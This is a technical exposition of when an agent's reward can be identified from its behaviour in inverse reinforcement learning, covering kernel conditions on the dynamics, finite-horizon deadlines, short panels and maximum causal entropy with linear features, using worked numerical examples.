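When two actions earn the same immediate reward, the agent can prefer one only because of where it leads. The log odds of choosing one over the other therefore measure differences in the value of the next states. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the policy if and only if some v solves these equations in every state. Comparing each action with one reference action a₀ is enough, which gives |S|(|A| − 1) linear equations in |S| unknowns.

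In the two-state example with λ = 1, the agent goes to B with probability 0.622, so its log odds in state A are 0.5. "Go to B" leads to B and "go to A" leads to A, so the equation is

0.5 = 0.5 [v(B) − v(A)],

and v(B) − v(A) = 1. Only v(A) remains unknown. The formula for "go to A" gives r(A) = −0.974 + 0.5v(A) in state A and r(B) = −0.974 + v(B) − 0.5v(A) in state B, so r(B) − r(A) = v(B) − v(A) = 1, as in the original reward. Changing v(A) while keeping the difference at 1 only adds a constant to both rewards. Without the state-only assumption, the same policy was consistent with a reward that favored A.

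### The kernel condition

Let P(a) be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. If two functions v solve the equations, their difference κ satisfies

[P(a) − P(a₀)] κ = 0 for every action a.

κ lies in the kernel of every transition difference, so the agent's choice of action does not affect the expected value of κ in the next state. Constant vectors always have this property because probabilities add up to 1. Cao and colleagues prove that, if some state-only reward fits the policy, the policy determines that reward up to a constant exactly when constant vectors are the only vectors with this property.

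If the kernel contains only constants, v is known up to a constant c. Adding c to v adds (1 − γ)c to the reward in every state, so the reward is also known up to a constant. Conversely, suppose the kernel contains a non-constant κ. Adding κ to v changes the reward by κ(s) − γE[κ(s')|s,a], which doesn't depend on the action, so the new reward is also state-only and fits the same policy. This change isn't constant across states, because it is at least (1 − γ) max κ where κ is largest and at most (1 − γ) min κ where κ is smallest.

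The result requires a discount factor γ above zero, although Cao and colleagues also state it for γ = 0. With γ = 0, the agent ignores where its actions lead, so it chooses all actions equally often under any state-only reward.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the condition can be checked by stacking the matrices P(a) − P(a₀) on top of each other and computing the rank, which must be |S| − 1. They also show that the same rank determines whether an observer can recover an action-dependent reward from the behavior of two agents who share the environment and the reward but have different discount factors.

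The condition also applies to a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, because the reward classes are the same under both models. The equations for v are the same too, but we again subtract λ log max_b π(b|s) from the reward in each state.

### Testing the assumption

State B gives a second equation for the same unknown. The log odds there are also 0.5, so v(B) − v(A) is again 1, which agrees with the first equation. If the reward depended on the action, the two equations could disagree.

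Suppose that switching states costs the agent 0.25. It then goes to B with probability 0.570 from A and 0.686 from B. The log odds are 0.282 and 0.782, so one equation gives v(B) − v(A) = 0.565 and the other gives 1.565. No v satisfies both, so no state-only reward explains the behavior. With 100 observed choices in each state, the gap of 0.5 between the log odds has a standard error of about 0.30 and could be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, the standard error is about 0.09.

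When the kernel condition holds, there are |S|(|A| − 1) equations for |S| − 1 unknown differences, which leaves |S|(|A| − 2) + 1 such checks. An environment with 10 states and 5 actions has 31, but an environment with two actions has only one, however many states there are.

The observer doesn't need to know λ or γ to run the test, because changing either one rescales v without affecting whether the equations have a solution. For the same reason, the test can't reveal that the observer has the wrong value for either. An observer who believes that γ is 0.25 in the original example would find no contradiction and conclude that B's reward is 2 higher than A's.

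When the equations contradict each other, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution for v and computing an action-dependent reward from it. This keeps the differences between actions small. In the switching example, the least-squares difference in v is 1.065, the average of 0.565 and 1.565. This happens to be the agent's true difference in soft value, so the formula returns the true reward up to a constant, including the switching cost. But least squares divides the discrepancy evenly between the two states. If leaving A cost the agent 0.5 and leaving B cost nothing, the method would give a cost of 0.25 in each direction and an advantage of 0.75 for B instead of 1.

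### Linked states

An earlier condition on the dynamics comes from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from those of a learning agent, while the learning agent tries to make its own transitions indistinguishable. The classifier gives each transition the score

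g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

and compares it with the logarithm of the learning agent's action probability. The function g should become the reward, while h absorbs the shaping. Once the two agents behave identically, the score has to equal log π(a|s) (with λ = 1). The method therefore faces the same problem as before, because g is the reward only if there is just one way to split log π between g and h.

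Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to both of them in one step. If s₁ is linked to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, then s₁ also counts as linked to s₃. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked. (Cao and colleagues find the name unfortunate, because the states of such an environment can't be split into separate groups.) Fu and colleagues argue that if two state-only rewards have the same soft-optimal policy, the difference between their soft values must be the same in all the states that can follow a given state. In a decomposable environment, this difference is therefore the same in every state, so the rewards differ only by a constant.

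A commuter's routine shows why links matter. Every morning she leaves one of two homes for one of two workplaces, and every evening she returns to one of the homes. The homes are linked to each other and so are the workplaces, but no home is linked to a workplace. Suppose γ = 0.5, and the reward rises by 1 at both workplaces and falls by 2 at both homes. A day at work followed by a night at home then adds 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 to her return. If she starts at home, her return falls by 2 whatever she does. Her behavior therefore doesn't change, and an observer can't learn from it whether she likes work better than home, only which workplace she prefers and by how much. In general, when two groups of states always alternate, adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ in the other has no effect on the policy. Cao and colleagues use this construction to show that links are necessary.

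The problem would be solved if the commuter could stay at one of her homes for the day. That home would then lead both to itself and to the workplaces, and her choice between staying and going to work would show how the rewards of home and work compare. Fu and colleagues likewise mention adding a transition from each state to itself as a way to satisfy their condition.

Cao and colleagues object that Fu and colleagues don't say precisely what role the choice of action plays in the condition, and that on some readings the condition isn't sufficient. In Cao and colleagues' simplest counterexample, the agent has only one action, which can lead to any state. All states are therefore linked, but the agent's behavior reveals nothing about its reward because it has no choices to make.

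The commuter's case also depends on her being able to choose to stay where she is. If she can't, but a transport strike keeps her there 10% of the time, each state can lead to itself and all four states are linked. But the strike affects both options equally, so it only shrinks every transition difference by 10% and leaves their kernel unchanged. We still can't tell from her behavior whether she prefers work to home.

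The error is in the step from expected values to individual states. The equations require κ to have the same expected value under every action. If actions have deterministic outcomes, κ must be equal in all the states the agent can choose between. If outcomes are random, κ can differ between states and still have the same expected value under every action. For example, suppose an environment has three states, low, middle and high, and in each of them the agent can either move to the middle or toss a fair coin between low and high. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 respectively, the agent is indifferent and chooses each option half the time. It would do the same if the rewards were 0, 10 and 20, or 2, 1 and 0, or all equal. All three states are linked, but the policy reveals only how the middle reward compares with the average of the other two.

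Cao and colleagues correct the condition by requiring that, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities equal the number of possible next states. If this requirement holds, or if all transitions are deterministic, the policy identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked.

To see why, take a state with k possible next states and k independent actions. If κ has the same expected value m under all these actions, then κ − m has an expected value of zero under k independent distributions over k states. It must therefore be zero in every one of those states, so κ equals m in all of them. As before, the links extend this equality to all linked states. If some states aren't linked, then a κ that is 1 in one linked group and 0 everywhere else is in the kernel but isn't constant. In the coin example, a third action that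 leads to low with probability 0.75 and to high with probability 0.25 would be enough to determine the reward.

Having that many actions is sufficient but not necessary, because equations from different states can be combined. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. A state with 4 actions can't have 16 independent distributions, but the 16 states together give 48 equations for 15 unknown differences, which is normally enough when the transition probabilities are random. AIRL recovered the true reward when they restricted it to state-only rewards. The coin example fails because all three states give the same equation.

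Kang reaches the same requirement for random transitions and points out another difficulty, specific to AIRL. The classifier's score depends on the state the agent reached, while log π(a|s) doesn't, so there may be no g and h that make them equal. Replacing h(s') with its expected value removes this mismatch, but the dynamics still have to satisfy the kernel condition for the observer to recover the reward.

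Later work has sometimes overlooked the role of actions. *f-IRL* (2020), which learns a state-only reward by matching how often the demonstrator visits each state, relies on the original decomposability condition to claim that it recovers the reward up to a constant. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities averaged over the agent's actions. But averaging discards the differences between actions, which are the only source of information about v. For example, if an agent has only one action, which moves it to either of two states with equal probability, the rank condition holds but the agent's behavior reveals nothing about its reward.

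Their own counterexample to decomposability has the opposite problem. It has three states, and the agent can never leave the first or the third. From the second, it reaches each of the three states with probability 1/3. Because P − I has rank 1, they conclude that an observer can't recover the reward. This is correct if the next state is random whatever the agent does. But if the agent has three actions that each lead to a different state and happens to choose them equally often, the observer learns that all three states have the same soft value. If every state also has the same number of actions, the reward must be constant. P is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can determine whether the reward is recoverable.

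### What the agent cannot influence

In each of these failures, the agent can't affect some aspect of its future, so its choices don't reveal how it values that aspect. The commuter can't change how she divides her time between home and work. An agent that never returns to its starting state collects the reward there once whatever it does, so an observer can't infer that reward.

The most common case in practice where recovery fails is probably a variable like the weather, which evolves on its own. Rolland and colleagues prove that when part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each one's environment. For a state-only reward, this is because the expected value of any function of tomorrow's weather is the same under every action, so all such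 functions are in the kernel. An observer may be able to learn that a sailor prefers the harbor to the open sea in a storm, but not how much she dislikes storms themselves. This does not matter as long as the weather stays outside her control, since adding a reward for sunshine then raises the return of every policy by the same amount.

Small details of an environment can determine whether the condition holds. Rolland and colleagues found that it holds in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent moves up, down, left or right and sometimes slips to a random neighboring cell. This depends on the walls. If we color the cells like a chessboard, every move between cells changes the color, but the agent can stay on the same color by walking into a wall. If the edges of the grid wrapped around instead, the agent would change color at every step, and an observer could add c to the reward of every black cell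 and subtract c/γ from that of every white one without changing the policy.

When the dynamics barely satisfy the condition, small errors in the estimated policy can produce large errors in the recovered reward.

### When the reward depends on the action

Real agents often care about what they do as well as where they are. Driving uses fuel and running takes effort, but assuming a state-only reward rules out penalties for either. If the test fails, the observer knows that something is wrong. But the test can pass even when the true reward depends on actions, because some action-dependent rewards differ from a state-only reward only by shaping.

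Suppose that in the two-state example choosing "go to B" reduces the reward by 1 in either state, and that being in B still gives 1 more reward than being in A. The soft value of B is still 1 higher, so "go to B" is better by 0.5 in future value but worse by 1 in immediate reward. Its log odds are −0.5 in both states, and the agent goes to B only 38% of the time. If an observer assumes a state-only reward, both equations give v(B) − v(A) = −1, so they are consistent. The observer would conclude that being in A gives 1 more reward than being in B, when the opposite is true.

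Since the two rewards differ only by shaping, the error matters only when the environment changes. If the two actions swap effects, the agent can reach B by choosing "go to A", which carries no penalty. It will do so with probability 0.818, but the inferred reward implies a probability of 0.378.

Fu and colleagues justify the restriction by arguing that rewards need to work in new environments. They prove that if the true reward is state-only, any reward that leads to the same policy under all dynamics must also be state-only. Their experiments also support the restriction. In the random environments, AIRL with action-dependent rewards learned something close to the advantage, and after the dynamics changed, this reward produced a policy only slightly better than random. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run and then disabled two of its legs. On the disabled robot, a policy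 optimized for the state-only reward scored 130, and one optimized for the true reward scored 316. A policy that another imitation method had learned on the intact robot scored −59 when reused without retraining.

Restricting AIRL to state-only rewards lowered its scores when no transfer was necessary. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, it scored 1,840 with action-dependent rewards, about the same as the demonstrator, and 892 with state-only rewards. The drop was much smaller on three other tasks. Based on the scores alone, the gap on Half-Cheetah could mean either that no state-only reward could explain the demonstrator's behavior or that such a reward was harder to learn from.

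Kang prefers anchor actions, which work whether or not states are linked. However, no behavior can show that the observer chose the wrong anchor rewards. Behavior can show that the state-only assumption is wrong, although it would not reveal a penalty like the one for "go to B". An observer who cannot defend either assumption may still be able to use a deadline, because an agent with a fixed reward changes its behavior as the end approaches.

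## Rewards that stay constant over a finite horizon

Suppose an agent makes T choices, knows this, and receives nothing after the last one. Its reward may depend on the action but doesn't change over time. At the last step there is no future reward to consider, so the log odds between two actions reflect only their difference in immediate reward. One step earlier, the log odds also reflect the value of the next state. Comparing the two steps therefore separates immediate from future reward.

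This resolves the case where the state-only assumption gave the wrong answer, in which the reward is 1 higher in B than in A but choosing "go to B" lowers it by 1. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the agent goes to B with probability 0.269 at the last step and 0.378 at every earlier step. The log odds are −1 at the last step, which shows that "go to B" lowers the reward by 1, and −0.5 at earlier steps. The difference of 0.5 must equal 0.5[V(B) − V(A)], where V is the soft value at the last step, so V(B) − V(A) = 1. Since "go to B" lowers the reward by the same amount in both states, the rewards in B must be 1 higher than those in A, as they are.

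For the general case, number the steps from 0 to T − 1, let v be the soft value at the last step, and let g(s) be a known reward for finishing in state s, often zero. The last step gives

r(s,a) = λ log π_{T−1}(a|s) + v(s) − γE[g(s')|s,a],

which leaves one unknown number per state. Subtracting this from the same equation at an earlier step t removes the reward:

λ log [π_t(a|s)/π_{T−1}(a|s)] = v(s) − V_t(s) + γE[V_{t+1}(s') − g(s')|s,a].

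These equations hold for every action, so each earlier step can add information about v. Whether they determine v up to a constant depends on which states the agent can reach and how long the horizon is.

### From returns to rewards

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes weak from strong identifiability. An MDP is weakly identifiable if two rewards produce the same behavior exactly when their returns differ by a constant across all trajectories from the same starting state. It is strongly identifiable if they produce the same behavior exactly when the rewards themselves differ by a constant.

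With deterministic transitions and one starting state, weak identifiability always holds, because the agent's choice probabilities along a trajectory determine the trajectory's return up to a constant. It can fail when transitions are random. If every action leads to a uniformly random state, the agent acts the same way whether or not one state's reward is 10 higher than the others', even though the higher reward raises the return of trajectories through that state.

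What remains is to work out the rewards from the returns. Kim and colleagues write down a matrix with one row for each path and one column for each state-action pair, and fill in how often the path uses the pair. For the two-state example with a start in A and two choices, the matrix is:

| Choices | A, go to A | A, go to B | B, go to A | B, go to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to A, go to A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
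| go to A, go to B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| go to B, go to A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| go to B, go to B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without discounting, multiplying this matrix by the four rewards gives the four returns. The matrix has rank 4, so the returns determine the rewards. The observer knows the returns only up to a common constant and therefore learns the rewards only up to a constant.

Kim and colleagues avoid listing paths by drawing a graph with a node for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. The graph is coverable if, for some number T₀, the agent can get from one of its starting nodes to every node in exactly T₀ steps. If the graph is coverable and the horizon is at least 2T₀ + 1 choices, weak identifiability implies strong identifiability. In the two-state example, T₀ is 2, so the bound is five choices, although two are enough.

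If the agent can get from every node to every other, coverability is also necessary, and it is equivalent to aperiodicity, which means that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single action that leaves the agent where it is creates a cycle of length 1, which makes such a graph aperiodic. The commuter's graph has only cycles of even length because she alternates between homes and workplaces, so we can't learn from her behavior how she compares home with work, however long the horizon.

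Kim and colleagues turn these conditions into two tests. When all nodes can reach one another, Denardo's 1977 algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of the cycle lengths in time proportional to the number of arrows. Otherwise, for a graph with n nodes, they raise the transition matrix to the power n² and check whether the rows for the starting nodes contain any zeros, which takes time of order n³ log n. Passing shows that a long enough horizon exists, but failing is inconclusive. For example, an agent might start in one of two states and either stay there or move to a shared third state that it never leaves. Neither starting state can be reached from the other, but trajectories from each show how its rewards compare with those in the third state.

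They advise neuroscientists who want to learn what a mouse values by watching it in a maze to give the mouse the option of staying still. The mouse would also need to know when the session ends, or its behavior wouldn't change as the end approached.

### Counting visits to states

Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and a known final reward g. The last step determines how the actions in each state compare, so two rewards that fit that step can differ only by some function of the state, κ(s). They therefore only need to count visits to states. With deterministic transitions, the observer can't detect κ if κ adds the same total to every path.

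Their example has three states. From A the agent can move to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. It starts in A and makes seven choices, without discounting. These are four of its possible paths:

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A C B A C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose κ adds x to the reward in A, y in B and z in C. If the top two paths gain the same total, then 3x + 2y + 2z = 3x + 3y + z, so y = z. If the top and bottom paths also gain the same total, then substituting y for z gives 3x + 4y = 4x + 3y, so x = y. Therefore κ goes undetected only if it adds the same constant in A, B and C. Equivalently, the matrix of visits has rank 3, even though two of its rows are identical.

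Five choices are enough instead of seven. The paths ABABA, ABACB and ACBAC have visit counts (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2), which also have rank 3. Without discounting, four choices are too few, because every path visits A exactly twice and the observer can't detect a bonus for A. With discounting, four are enough, because ABAB returns to A a step earlier than ACBA does, so a bonus for A makes the shorter loop more attractive.

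With the deadline, we can identify the reward here, which we couldn't do over an infinite horizon just by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. That assumption isn't enough because no state leads both to A and to another state, so A has no link to B or C.

Cao and colleagues define two conditions for MDPs with random transitions. An MDP has full access at horizon T if the agent has a positive probability of being in any given state when it makes its last choice. Each sequence of actions gives a vector of the expected discounted number of visits to each state over the T steps, and the MDP has full action-rank if |S| of these vectors are linearly independent. Cao and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that if both conditions hold and some constant-in-time reward fits the policy, then the policy at every step and the final reward g determine that reward up to a constant.

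The proof applies the equation for earlier steps repeatedly, from the start to the end. For any sequence of actions, this gives

V₀(s₀) = (expected discounted visits) · v + a known number.

The left-hand side is the same for every sequence, so |S| independent lists of visits determine v uniquely once V₀(s₀) is fixed. Changing V₀(s₀) only adds a constant to v and to the reward.

Under Theorem 3, full access at some sufficiently long horizon is necessary. This condition rules out agents that can never return to their starting state, and agents like the commuter, whose return trip lengths all share a common factor greater than 1.

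The horizon T that is enough depends on d, the largest number of transitions the agent needs to reach any state from the start. With deterministic transitions, T = d + 1 is enough if the agent can stay in its starting state, and T = d + RR' is enough if it can return to the start in R steps and in R' steps, where R and R' have no common factor. Longer horizons also work. The agent can fill time with these loops, so paths to different states can all have the same length. In the three-state example, d = 1 and the loops have lengths 2 and 3, so T = 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 is enough. In the two-state example, the formula gives 2, which is the true minimum.

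The same horizons work for random transitions if every state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Otherwise, a deadline may not help. In the earlier example with a coin toss between low and high, the two states remain equally likely whatever the agent does, so no deadline lets us learn how they compare.

Theorem 4 also has a converse: with full access but without full action-rank, the reward remains ambiguous. Under random transitions, this is true only if a "sequence of actions" may include rules that depend on the state. Suppose an agent starts in a lobby, where it can wait or let a coin send it to room B or room C, and in either room it can stay or switch to the other. Any fixed sequence of actions makes B and C equally likely, so the rank never reaches 3. But we can infer which room the agent prefers, and by how much, from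 how its choice between staying and switching changes near the deadline. The converse holds if a rule such as "stay in B, switch in C" counts as a single action in a larger set, an option Cao and colleagues mention elsewhere in the paper.

### A faster test

Listing sequences of actions quickly becomes impractical. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, keep the equations for the individual steps instead:

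r(s,a) + γE[V_{t+1}(s')|s,a] − V_t(s) = λ log π_t(a|s),

with one equation for every action in every state that the agent can occupy at time t. The unknowns are the rewards and the soft values, and the final reward is zero. A constant-in-time reward fits the policy exactly when this linear system has a solution, so the observer can test that assumption too. Replacing the right-hand side with zero gives all the changes to the reward that leave the policy unchanged. The MDP is strongly identifiable when these changes form a one-dimensional space, which then contains only the constants.

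For a 5-by-5 grid with four actions and 15 choices, the system has at most 1,500 equations in 475 unknowns. The full action-rank condition would involve 4¹⁴ action sequences, about 268 million. The system also gives the right answer for the lobby, because it treats each state separately.

Shehab and colleagues add an intermediate notion, almost-strong identifiability, for MDPs with several starting states. Under this notion, two rewards produce the same behavior exactly when their returns differ by the same constant on every trajectory, regardless of starting state. Suppose the commuter may start at home or at work, and we add 1 to the reward at both homes without discounting. Over two steps, every trajectory gains 1. Over three steps, trajectories that start at home gain 2 and those that start at work gain 1. The change is undetectable in both cases, but over three steps the gain depends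 on the starting state, which rules out almost-strong identifiability and leaves only the weak kind.

The test for weak or almost-strong identifiability is whether each undetectable change to the reward adds the same amount to the return of every relevant trajectory. Processing trajectories one at a time saves memory, but the number of trajectories still typically grows exponentially with the horizon.

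In the grid experiments, each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves to a random neighboring cell or stays where it is. When the agent makes 15 choices, the open grid is strongly identifiable from any single starting cell. Kim and colleagues had asked whether MDPs with random transitions are ever weakly identifiable. This grid is an example, since strong identifiability implies weak. The grid is no longer strongly identifiable if the agent can never stay in place. The same is true if the agent starts in a strip of cells that it can leave but not re-enter, because the rewards in the strip are then ambiguous.

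Restricting the form of the reward can make it identifiable despite such barriers. In one blocked grid, Shehab and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to a burger joint and a charging station. They describe four placements of these landmarks, and in each the policy determined the reward at least up to a constant. In three of the four, it also determined the constant, because no nonzero combination of the two distances was the same in every cell. If the landmarks were in opposite corners, the distances would always add up to 8 and the constant would remain ambiguous.

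### When the observer does not see the end

All these results require a known final reward g. If g is unknown, potential shaping again makes the reward ambiguous. Shaping the reward with any ψ(s) and adding ψ(s) to the final reward leaves the policy unchanged at every step. The shaped reward is also constant over time, so a longer horizon can't rule it out.

The same thing happens if the data end before the agent's last choice, because the observer doesn't know the soft value at the end of the data. Economists call such data a short panel. For example, a survey might follow workers for five years when they have decades of decisions left. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2013) shows that the additional ambiguity is comparable to the number of states over which that value is defined.

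An observer who mistakes the end of the data for the agent's deadline will infer the wrong reward, and the data won't show the mistake. In the original two-state example with λ = 1, the agent goes to B with probability 0.622 at every step except the last, when it chooses A and B with equal probability. An observer who misses the last step and takes the one before it for the end sees constant log odds of 0.5 for going to B. They would conclude that going to B gives 0.5 more reward than going to A in either state, and that A and B are otherwise equally good. This inferred reward is the myopic reward plus a constant, and it fits every observed step perfectly.

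Arcidiacono and Miller describe ways to recover payoffs from a short panel. One uses actions that erase the effects of earlier choices, as replacing a bus engine does. The unknown later value then cancels when we compare two courses of action that both end in a replacement. This method still requires an assumption about the payoff of replacement. Another assumes that payoffs are stable over time. The shaping argument shows that stability isn't enough if the transition probabilities are also constant and no action's payoff is known. If the transition probabilities change during the observed period, a fixed ψ generally produces a shaping term that changes too, so requiring a constant reward rules out that ψ.

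In *Identifying dynamic discrete choice models off short panels* (2020), Arcidiacono and Miller show that, even without knowing the payoffs, one can use a short panel to predict choices under a temporary policy that changes them, such as a one-year subsidy. Predicting the effects of new transition probabilities generally requires more structure.

An observer who sees the deadline may still not know the discount factor. In the two-state example, the change at the last step reveals only the product γ[v(B) − v(A)], so a discount factor of 0.25 fits as well as the true value of 0.5. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study restrictions that can help, such as assuming that an action has the same immediate payoff in two different states. Several discount factors may fit even with such a restriction. In one of their three-state examples,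 both 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices. The assumption that payoffs don't change over time can serve as such a restriction when there is a deadline, but not in a stationary model.

### Rewards that change over time

If the reward may change at every step, the finite horizon no longer helps identify it. For any soft values assigned to every state at every step before the end, some reward fits them, so T|S| parameters remain free. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for a simple reward among these.

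One of their methods finds a reward that changes as few times as possible. It works backward from the deadline, extending each interval for as long as some constant reward fits the policy, then starting a new one. Extending each interval as far as possible can't increase the number of changes, because shaping can adapt a constant reward to any soft value at the end of its interval. Their proof adjusts the reward only at the interval's last step, which would make the reward vary, but shaping it throughout the interval fixes the proof. The algorithm is exact and runs in polynomial time.

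The method needs a lot of data, however, because each trajectory shows only one choice at each time step. In a 5-by-5 grid with 50 steps and five changes in the reward, it found all five changes when given the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. With less data, Shehab and colleagues allow a wider margin of error around the estimated policy, so a reward with fewer changes fits.

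Their other method assumes that the reward at every step combines the same few unknown features with changing weights. A matrix whose columns are the rewards at each time step therefore has low rank. Minimizing the rank directly is hard, so they minimize the sum of the matrix's singular values. They tested this on an agent whose interest in two places, home and water, drifted over time. After they added barriers to the grid, the policy computed from the inferred reward had a log-likelihood of −1.252 on trajectories generated under the true reward, compared with −1.250 for the true policy and −1.324 for a policy based on a reward that couldn't change over time. This is good evidence for the method when the true reward has this structure, but we can't confirm from the policy alone that the reward has it.

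## When maximum causal entropy gives unique weights for a linear reward

Many applications model the reward as a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), so the observer estimates only the weights θ. For example, a driver's reward might combine travel time, tolls and left turns. These three weights are far fewer unknowns than a separate reward for every state and action, and observed behavior often determines them uniquely. Different weights can still explain the same behavior, even when no feature is a linear combination of the others.

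### Matching features

Given the demonstrator's feature expectations f_D, the MCE method searches for a policy π with the same feature expectations, f(π) = f_D. The expected return of π is θ·f(π), so π has the same expected return as the demonstrator under every θ, including the true one.

In the two-state example with λ = 1 and a start in A, suppose the reward is linear in two features. "Is in B" equals 1 whenever the agent acts in B, and "goes to B" equals 1 whenever the agent chooses to go to B. The original reward has weights θ = (1, 0), and the MCE agent goes to B with probability 0.622 from either state. Its discounted totals are 0.622 for "is in B" and 1.245 for "goes to B".

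No deterministic policy produces these totals, but many random ones do. For example, an agent that goes to B 70% of the time from A and 45% of the time from B matches both totals. The MCE method picks the matching policy with the highest causal entropy. The discounted entropy is 1.326 for the demonstrator's policy and 1.270 for this alternative.

In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the maximum causal entropy (MCE) method on a simulated helicopter. They generated five imperfect attempts at hovering, each 100 steps long, by adding noise to an optimal controller. A rival method was designed to find a cost function that made these demonstrations optimal, but its controller performed poorly because no optimal flight had the same features as the demonstrations. The controller based on the MCE cost function did at least as well as the demonstrations under the original cost.

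### The dual problem

Write H(π) for the discounted causal entropy. The problem is to maximize λH(π) subject to f(π) = f_D. Giving each constraint a multiplier θ_i turns the objective into

λH(π) + θ·[f(π) − f_D].

For fixed θ, the best policy is the soft-optimal policy π_θ for the reward θ·φ. Let J*(θ) be the largest achievable value of θ·f(π) + λH(π), which is the expected soft value of the starting state. The dual problem is to minimize

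D(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·f_D.

A small change in θ affects J* directly, at the rate f(π_θ), and also through the resulting change in policy. The second effect is zero to first order because π_θ was already the best policy. Hence

∇D(θ) = f(π_θ) − f_D.

When the gradient is zero, π_θ matches the demonstrator's features. It also has the highest entropy of all the policies that do, because any other matching policy π satisfies

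θ·f_D + λH(π) ≤ J*(θ) = θ·f_D + λH(π_θ).

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that uses the gradient. The observer repeatedly solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, follows the resulting policy forward to compute its feature expectations, and raises the weight of each feature whose total is lower than the demonstrator's.

In the two-state example, the dual has a simple form. Being in B adds θ₁ to the reward, and a choice made now affects the agent's location only at the next step, so the log odds of going to B are c = θ₂ + 0.5θ₁. Working out J* gives

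D(θ) = 2[log(1 + e^c) − 0.622c].

This is smallest when c = 0.5. All weights on the line θ₂ + 0.5θ₁ = 0.5 satisfy this condition, including (1, 0) and (0, 0.5).

### A unique policy without unique weights

The MCE policy is unique. Each θ has only one soft-optimal policy, and only one policy has the highest causal entropy among those that match the features (apart from its behavior in unreachable states). The second fact holds because causal entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure. If two different feature-matching occupancy measures both had the highest entropy, their average would also match the features and would have higher entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove the corresponding result for every strictly convex penalty on the policy.

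The dual is also convex. For any fixed policy, θ·f(π) + λH(π) is linear in θ plus a constant, and the maximum of such functions is convex. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

Neither property makes the weights unique, because a convex function can reach its minimum at many points. In the example, these points form a line, and the gradient is always parallel to (0.5, 1), so descent never moves along that line. With small steps, it ends at (0.2, 0.4) if it starts at (0, 0), and at (0.6, 0.2) if it starts at (1, 1). Both results give the demonstrator's policy, but they divide the agent's preference for B differently between being there and choosing to go there.

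If the true reward belongs to the linear class, its weights make the gradient zero, so the fitted policy is the demonstrator's own. Otherwise the fitted policy can match the demonstrator's features but differ from its policy. For example, if the agent loses 0.25 in reward whenever it switches states, as in an earlier example, it goes to B with probability 0.570 from A and 0.686 from B. An observer whose only feature is "is in B" would fit a policy that goes to B with probability 0.605 from either state. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, in the documentation of the econirl software package, describes feature matching as recovering rewards only within the span of the supplied features.

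### The exact condition

The weights are unique when the dual curves upward in every direction. To measure the curvature, treat a feature φ_i as if it were the reward, leave out entropy, and let A_i(s,a) be the advantage of action a under π_θ. In the 2026 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the matrix of second derivatives of the dual, the Hessian, has entries

H_ij(θ) = (1/λ) E[ Σ A_i(s_t,a_t) A_j(s_t,a_t) ], summed over time steps.

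The formula combines two effects. Raising the weight θ_j changes log π_θ(a|s) at the rate A_j(s,a)/λ, because log π_θ = (Q − V)/λ. Making action a more likely in state s then changes the expected total of feature i in proportion to A_i(s,a).

Now change the weights in some direction ξ. This adds ξ·φ to the reward, and the advantage of the added reward is A_ξ = Σ ξ_i A_i. The curvature in that direction is

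(1/λ) E[ Σ A_ξ(s_t,a_t)² ].

A sum of squares has mean zero only if every term is zero with probability one, so the curvature is zero exactly when the added reward has zero advantage along the agent's trajectories. The earlier theorem for general spaces implies that the added reward is then a shaping term on the state-action pairs that the agent visits. The weights are therefore unique if and only if no nonzero combination of the features is such a shaping term.

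The flat directions don't depend on θ, because the dynamics determine which rewards are shaping terms and all soft-optimal policies in an environment visit the same state-action pairs. An observer can therefore check whether the weights will be unique before seeing any data, by computing the Hessian at any θ. The curvature in the other directions does depend on θ, and it affects how much data the observer needs.

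The corollary covers T choices without discounting. The same argument works for a discounted infinite horizon if we multiply each term in the sum by γ^t. In the two-state example, choosing "go to B" instead of "go to A" raises the discounted total of "goes to B" by 1 and that of "is in B" by 0.5. The advantages of "is in B" are therefore always half those of "goes to B". The Hessian has diagonal entries of 0.118 for "is in B" and 0.470 for "goes to B", the other two entries are 0.235, and its determinant is zero.

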